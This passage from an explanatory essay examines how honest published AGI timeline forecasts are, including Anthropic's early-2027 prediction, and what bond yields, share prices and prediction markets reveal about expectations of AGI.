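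An AI company can use an early date to attract investors and staff, but the date may also lead a government to regulate the company, and it will be embarrassing if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Some company dates are targets. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke in 2025 of automated AI research by March 2028, he called it an internal goal and said the company might be quite wrong. A manager may set an ambitious target to motivate people, and anyone who records it as a median forecast will think the company expects AGI sooner than it does.

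Safety advocates have reason to stress early dates because they make the danger seem urgent, but advocates could lose the public's trust if a date passes without AGI. They can also influence an audience without misreporting anything. An advocate whose median is 2040 might truthfully give a 15% chance of AGI by 2030 and leave out the median, and listeners will remember 2030.

A sceptic who has built a career on the limits of AI may lose standing by admitting that AGI could be close. A late date is also safer than an early one, since nobody can prove it wrong until AGI arrives. If most experts start to expect AGI soon, a sceptic can also gain attention by continuing to forecast a late date.

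Forecasters who are known for a date can get bad press for changing it. Newspapers exaggerated Kokotajlo's retreat from *AI 2027*, for example. Someone who wanted to avoid such coverage might move their published date from 2028 to 2034 in three small steps. Each revision would then help to predict the next, a pattern Nordhaus and Durlauf found among economic forecasters. A forecaster who was slow to take in new evidence would produce the same pattern. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't seem to have been hiding reversals, since they have published moves in both directions within a year and given their reasons.

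### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for its AI action plan, and wrote in a blog post about them that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such AI as able to work alone for weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

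Anthropic's confidence in its forecast is hard to determine. Its blog post attributed the prediction to an essay by Amodei, but he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The recommendations said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and elsewhere that it would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

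In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, made these statements checkable. It assumed that Anthropic had meant a probability of about 50%, and it took powerful AI to include the ability to automate AI research and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction would have failed if AI was obviously unable to do any of this by the start of July 2027.

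Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by March 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would need much faster progress than existing trends implied. METR's trend suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on test tasks that take a person 16 hours, but meeting the March date would probably require research engineering to be fully automated by then. Redwood also doubted that AI could speed up its own development enough to close the gap, estimating that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only 70%.

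The author had some sympathy for the reply that AI could hardly do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier, so trends based on that short history might be a poor guide.

If Anthropic meant 50%, a miss would be only moderate evidence for Redwood Research's view. Anthropic would have given a miss a 50% chance, and Redwood Research gave it 94%. The likelihood ratio is 0.94 / 0.5, or 1.9, so a reader who was undecided between them should move to 65% in favour of Redwood Research. Success would be much stronger evidence for Anthropic. The ratio would be 0.5 / 0.06, or 8.3, and the same reader should move to 89% in favour of Anthropic.

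Redwood Research described the progress that would lead to powerful AI in March 2027, so that the scenario could be checked before then. On that path, engineers at AI companies would work almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. The author expected them to work about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year. Even if progress had matched that path through June, the author would have raised the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to only about 15%.

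Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like the original prediction. FutureSearch's chart shows Amodei's date moving later during 2025, but Redwood Research knew of no public evidence that he or the company had changed their forecast. In 2026 Anthropic began to describe a faster pace of research, and METR's November report supported that description.

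That report favours Anthropic more than Redwood Research. The AI Futures Project inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from it. By Redwood Research's rough conversion, that would correspond to engineers working about ten times as fast, well above the factor of five on the path to powerful AI in March 2027. But the conversion is a guess, and Tadepalli has argued that such large gains are implausible.

The prediction could still easily fail. Even the AI Futures Project's trend extrapolations have a superhuman AI researcher arriving in July 2027 at the earliest, and Redwood Research considers such an AI less capable than powerful AI.

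### The case for sincerity

Amodei and Clark probably meant what they said. A company that only wanted to impress investors could have named a date five or ten years away, which would still excite them but couldn't be checked for a long time. Anthropic chose one within about two years. Amodei also predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research concluded that this hadn't come true, although it was complicated to judge. Someone carefully managing their reputation would have avoided such a prediction.

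Private statements also give the company some support. If companies were publicly giving earlier dates than they believed, we would expect their staff to give later dates in private, but the researchers who spoke privately to the *AI 2027* team gave early ones. However, Redwood Research's author knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI quite so soon, though many expected it only somewhat later.

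Selection can explain much of the difference between AI companies' forecasts and other people's. People who think AGI is close are more likely to found or join an AI company, and people who think it is both close and dangerous are more likely to work on safety. Journalists choose the most striking forecasts to report. So the dates that reach the public could be far too early on average even if everyone who gave one was sincere. Motivated belief could add to the effect, since Amodei can believe his forecast and still have been too easily convinced of it.

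### Possible signs of strategic reporting

An observer can look for behaviour that is more common among strategic reporters than among sincere ones, but several common signs are about as weak as the one in this example. If 80% of strategic reporters would refuse to bet on their forecasts, but so would 60% of sincere forecasters, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.33. An observer who thought a forecaster was 20% likely to be strategic should then raise that estimate only to 25% after a refusal.

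Forecasters have less to gain from misreporting when they are anonymous, so a gap between public and anonymous forecasts may be a sign of misreporting. Marinovic and colleagues compared the public *Business Week* forecasts with an anonymous survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found that the anonymous forecasts were more spread out. This could mean that people herd in public, but different people may have answered, and anonymous forecasters may take less care. Matching forecasts wouldn't prove honesty either, because forecasters often send the anonymous survey the numbers they prepared for the public. A better test would tell a randomly chosen half of an expert panel that their AGI dates would appear under their names.

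A person who really expects AGI soon may refuse to bet on it because they expect money to be worth less to them afterwards. Suppose they are 80% sure of AGI by 2030 and can bet $1,000 on it at even odds. If money kept its value to them, they would expect to gain $600. If they think it will be only a tenth as useful to them after AGI, the expected value is 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $1,000, a loss of $120. The sceptic can solve this by paying them now and getting a larger sum back if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030. Accepting a small bet proves little about what a person believes, since $1,000 is cheap publicity for someone trying to raise millions.

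A forecaster whose predicted date for AGI is about to pass can avoid being wrong by weakening the definition. But people also change definitions because they have learned which abilities matter. Cotra, for example, openly explained why she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. Forecasters can reduce suspicion by giving dates for both the old and new definitions. Redwood Research's detailed account of "powerful AI" should make it easier to notice if Anthropic later accepts a less capable system as meeting that description.

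**Timing.** A forecast may appear just before a company raises money or a government decides on a policy. These events are so frequent that coincidences are common. If a company has one every six months, a third of its forecasts will fall within a month of one by chance. Officials also ask for forecasts when they are making decisions. Anthropic published its prediction while advising the White House, but Amodei's earlier essay had already named 2026 as a possibility, so the timing can't explain where the date came from. It might explain why "could" in the essay became "we expect" in the prediction, but so might a careless summary of the essay.

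## What financial and prediction markets add

An investor can tell a newspaper that AGI will arrive in 2028 without risking any money, but an investor who trades on that view loses money if it is wrong. Anyone who finds an essay convincing can also trade on it the same day. So if published analysis changes what people really believe about AGI, some of the change should show up in prices.

The largest markets are hard to use as AGI forecasts because bond yields and share prices depend on many other things. Markets specifically about AGI can be very small.

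### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) developed their prize-winning essay on interest rates into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They argue that people have little reason to save today if they expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. Real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should therefore rise if people expect AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction.

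The simplest version of this relationship is called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is expected consumption growth. ρ is impatience, which includes the chance of not living to spend the money, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and growth is 1%, the interest rate is 2%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that either causes human extinction or raises world economic growth above 30% a year. With growth at 30% and the other values unchanged, the interest rate is 31%.

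Investors who are unsure about AI would demand much less than that. Take a bond that makes a single payment in T years, and suppose investors see a probability p that extinction will make the payment worthless to them first. The bond's price falls by the fraction p, and its yield, the yearly return from holding it to the end, rises by:

extra yield = −ln(1 − p) / T

| Chance of extinction before the bond pays | Extra yield, 10-year bond | Extra yield, 30-year bond |
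|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Explosive growth has almost the same effect if it starts early enough. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be nearly 14 times as rich, and if σ is 1, they would value an extra dollar about a fourteenth as much as they do now.

Ten-year bonds are therefore a better test of early AGI dates than 30-year ones. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), the real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.92% on 16 November 2026. If that yield would have been 2% without AI, the formula implies that investors saw about a 9% chance of extinction or immediate explosive growth within ten years, and if it would have been zero, a 25% chance. The Metaculus community gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by April 2030.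 Investors who agreed, and who thought AGI would quickly bring extinction or explosive growth, would have pushed the yield up by at least 5 percentage points.

In their original essay, Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for low interest rates: transformative AI is probably decades away, or markets are badly wrong. A third is possible when interest rates are compared with AGI forecasts. A system could pass the Metaculus tests, including assembling a model car, without making the economy grow by 30% a year, so an investor could accept the Metaculus date and still be willing to hold bonds.

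### Objections to the argument

A risky future can make people save more, which lowers interest rates. Chow and colleagues include this in a longer version of the formula:

r = ρ + g / σ − Var / (2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth. Suppose AI raises expected growth from 1% to 2%, but also raises the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 20 percentage points. With σ at 1, faster growth adds one percentage point to the interest rate and the extra uncertainty subtracts two, so the rate falls. If expected growth rose to 30% instead, it would easily outweigh the same uncertainty.

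The gains from AI may also go to people who don't set the price of safe bonds. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which AGI automates most work, growth jumps from 2% to 11%, and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his summary, in which he advises caution in reading bond yields as a forecast of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues had found that growth still raised interest rates in models with unequal incomes, so the predicted effect of AGI on rates depends on modeling details that nobody can check in advance.

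Growth also might not make an extra dollar less valuable. If AI keeps inventing goods that people badly want, or if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, they will have as much reason to save as before. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions. Neither exception applies to the prospect of extinction, which would raise interest rates in all the models they examined.

Finally, the market could be wrong. Someone who thinks so can bet against long-term bonds and will profit as soon as other investors agree, without having to wait for AGI. But that may take years, and if extinction comes first, the bet never makes money. This makes the trade less attractive than it looks, especially to people who expect extinction.

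Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates were higher where and when people expected faster growth. This supports their theory for ordinary growth rates, but none of the forecasters expected anything like 30% growth, so applying the result to transformative AI requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

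### Why interest rates rose in 2026

Long-term rates have risen since the essay appeared. On 31 March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He thought this was still within the historical range and far below what we would see if investors shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. He added that interest rates could rule out explosive growth in the near future but would not clearly distinguish 5% growth from the usual 2% or 3%.

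The 30-year real rate had passed 3% by August, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验*, 2026). The ordinary 30-year yield, which includes expected inflation, peaked at 5.664% on 5 October and was 5.234% on 25 November, according to Morningstar (*30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%*, 2026). Inflation doesn't explain most of the increase, since Chinn (*Is It Real?*, 2026) found that the rise in ten-year rates between February and September was mainly in real rates.

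This is the direction Chow and colleagues predicted, but other causes could have produced it:

- Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.
- Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the US budget deficit, which was about 6% of national income.
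- Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, thinks traders have become more confident about ordinary economic growth.
- Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, as reported in The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

The 30-year real yield averaged 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, so it had risen by at least 0.4 points by August. If investors initially saw no chance of extinction or explosive growth within 30 years, and a change in that view caused the whole rise, they would now put the chance at about 12%. If it caused only a fifth of the rise, they would put the chance under 3%. AI companies' borrowing makes the cause of the rise harder to identify, because it raises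 rates even if lenders expect nothing unusual from AI.

### What bond yields did when new AI models came out

Too many things affect the level of interest rates for us to learn much about AGI from it, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how rates changed around AI model releases. The first version covered 15 releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for the main models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

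The study measured how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before a release to 30 trading days after it, and repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side. Many windows overlapped, so it used a regression to separate the releases. To find out how often such changes happen by chance, it replaced the real dates 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

Yields fell, although the simplest version of the interest rate argument predicts that they rise on good news about AI. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks after the release. It usually began 10 to 15 days before the release, perhaps because outsiders had early access to some models. After a correction for testing many bonds, the result was statistically significant for the shorter window (p = 0.039) but not for the longer one (p = 0.13).

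MIT Sloan, in an article on the first version, reported that bond prices had fallen. A fall in yields means that prices rose.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the main Metaculus AGI date moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) in the surrounding weeks. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the date moved earlier. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds over the shorter window, the change in yield and the change in the Metaculus date had a rank correlation of 0.61, so yields tended to fall most when the date moved earlier.

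This is also evidence about Metaculus. Newcomers to an AGI question can't move the market for US government debt, so if changes in the Metaculus date are related to changes in that market, some of the movement in the date probably reflects news that investors also noticed. But the relationship was weak and not statistically significant over the longer window. Events unrelated to AI could also have affected both, although the main result held for longer-dated bonds when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the mood of the news.

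It is much harder to say what investors had come to believe. Andrews and Farboodi consider several explanations for the fall in yields:

- Investors expected slower growth in consumption. In a simple model, each release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year.
- They thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, had become less likely. The same model would require a drop of about 0.1 points in the yearly probability per release.
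- They expected AI to make shareholders richer and other people poorer, as in Maresca's model, or to enrich wealthy households that save most of what they gain.
- They thought growth from AI would make US government debt safer.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue for the last of these in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They estimate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and, if fully priced in, lower yields by about 0.7 points. But the cost of insuring against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases. We would expect it to fall if investors had started to see the debt as safer.

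The first two explanations look implausible because their effects, added up over 30 releases, would mean that expected growth fell by about 1.5 percentage points a year while many people were becoming more excited about AI. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the model's assumptions are unrealistic and that their data can't settle which explanation is right.

It is also unclear why yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Those releases may not really have been disappointing. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around these releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. The type of model may matter too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can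 download. With so few releases, each further split of the data makes a chance pattern more likely.

### Could an essay move bond yields?

Nobody seems to have run this kind of event study on essays or reports about AGI dates, but the 30 model releases give a rough idea of what one could detect. The average yield change across those releases, a little over 0.1 points, was barely large enough to distinguish from noise. Averaging 30 independent events reduces noise by a factor of about 5.5, so a single essay would have to move yields by about 0.55 points over a similar period to be detectable.

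For a ten-year bond, that corresponds to investors raising their estimate of the chance of extinction or immediate explosive growth within ten years from 10% to about 15%. For a 30-year bond, their estimate for the next 30 years would have to rise from 10% to 24%. One essay seems unlikely to change the whole bond market's estimate that much. A study of 30 essays could detect an average rise from 10% to 11% in the ten-year estimate if all the essays pushed it in the same direction.

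A shorter window would help, but yields are volatile even over days. The 30-year yield fell by 0.245 percentage points in the eight trading days to 25 November 2026, and according to Morningstar it had last fallen as much only a month before. The analyst would also have to decide which direction counts as persuasion, because in Chow and colleagues' theory yields rise on news of earlier AGI, but Andrews and Farboodi found that they fell.

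The best-known case of an essay apparently moving a market involves the stock market. In February 2026, a firm called Citrini published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which companies have replaced so many office workers with AI that consumer spending collapses. Stocks fell at about the same time, though David Beckworth, the host of the Mercatus Center interview, said only that the market "allegedly" responded. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. He wasn't convinced by the memo's economics, because somebody has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces.

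If the essay did cause the fall, it did so through argument and vivid detail, because a story set in 2028 contains no new data about AI. But investors could have sold because they expected lower profits or expected other readers to sell, without changing their view of when AGI will arrive. Andrews and Farboodi also found that neither the S&P 500 index of large American companies nor the shares of the chip maker Nvidia responded clearly to the 30 model releases, and it would be odd for an essay to move the market more reliably than the models do.

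### Prediction markets on AGI

Prediction markets offer direct bets on AGI. A "yes" share typically pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 20 cents is usually read as a 20% chance. Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money, have both listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI by a given date. Such a contract is partly a bet on whether OpenAI will find it useful to make that announcement. The company could announce AGI early to impress investors, or another company could achieve AGI first and leave the "yes" shares worthless.

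Both platforms are large. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that people traded about $7 billion on Polymarket in 2024. But most of the attention goes to subjects such as elections, and a platform's total doesn't show how much money people have bet on a single AGI contract.

Traders also have little reason to correct a wrong price if they must wait years to be paid. Suppose "AGI by 2036" trades at 20 cents when the true chance is 5%. A trader who buys "no" for 80 cents will get back 95 cents on average, a return of only 1.7% a year over ten years. US government bonds paid about 5% in November 2026. Unless the platform pays interest on the money, a sensible trader will buy the bonds instead.

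In a thin market, one person can change the price. Suppose traders on an exchange have posted offers to sell 500 "yes" shares at 12 cents and 500 at 13 cents, and the next offer is at 20 cents. Someone who spends $125 buys all 1,000 of the cheaper shares, and the lowest offer rises from 12 cents to 20.

Manifold uses a formula instead, so that people can trade at any time. A program holds a stock of "yes" and "no" shares and, in the standard case, keeps the product of the two numbers constant. Moving the probability from p₁ to p₂ then costs:

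cost = √(yes shares × no shares) × (√(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − √(p₁ / (1 − p₁)))

If the program holds 1,000 shares of each kind, raising the probability from 50% to 55% costs 106 units of Manifold's currency. When Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment, users could turn 100 units into a $1 donation to charity, so this trade would have cost about a dollar.

Rasooly and Rozzi used this system to test how long the effect of a push lasts. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 yes-or-no markets, many of them about AI, and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. They bought "yes" shares in the first group until the probability rose by 5 points, bought "no" shares in the second until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. No push cost more than $2. This created a 10-point gap between the first two groups, which would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

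| Time since the bets | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months, even though the bets contained no information. Some of the markets had already closed by then, which should have reduced it. Rasooly and Rozzi think other traders took the new price as a sign that somebody knew something. The price changes were also small enough to look plausible, and a sudden jump of 40 points might have attracted more traders to correct it.

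Repeating the experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Earlier, the economist Colin Camerer had placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them before the race, and the bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Racegoers are used to judging horses and learn the result the same day, while people forecasting AGI have neither advantage.

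Pushes faded faster in markets with more traders and in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, which gave people another estimate to check. The Manifold copy of the Metaculus AGI question has that other estimate, but it has 23 traders, slightly fewer than the experiment's average of 27. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that wouldn't be settled by the end of 2025, because very long-running markets are less typical of those on other platforms. They acknowledge that these long-running markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

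These results matter even if nobody is trying to manipulate the market. Suppose an essay persuades one reader, whose bet adds 5 percentage points to a small market's probability of AGI by 2030. If the experiment is a good guide, about 3 of those points will remain two months later. An observer could easily conclude that the essay had permanently changed most traders' minds, even though only one of them had read it and the rest had deferred to the price.

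### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Share prices are a poor substitute for a forecast of AGI. Chow and colleagues preferred interest rates partly because it is unclear whether AGI would raise or lower share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth might increase their value. Share prices also respond to things that have little to do with when AGI will arrive.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would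 slow data centre construction.

A standard formula for the value of a share explains how such worries can lower prices so much:

price = next year's payment to shareholders / (required return − growth of payments)

A company's share price can fall without anyone changing the date they expect AGI. If a company will pay a dividend of $1 per share next year, the dividend will grow by 4% a year indefinitely, and investors require a return of 8% a year, a share is worth $25. If investors start to require 8.5% because the company's debts look riskier, the share is worth $22.22, a fall of 11%. A new limit on data centres that cut dividend growth to 3.5% would have the same effect if investors still required 8%.

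By early December, the Metaculus date for AGI and the AI Futures Project's dates had both moved earlier, so published forecasts had not moved later along with the shares.

Market moves around METR's report on faster AI research at Anthropic are hard to attribute to the report, because the election had taken place on 3 November and investors were revising their expectations about government borrowing and AI policy in the same week. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on the day METR published the report, which was the worst day for shares, and an event study using share prices would attribute the fall to strong evidence of AI progress. A study using bonds might find support for Chow and colleagues, because the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November. Under the formula for extinction risk, yields would rise by that amount if investors raised the chance of extinction within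 ten years from 10% to 12.6%.
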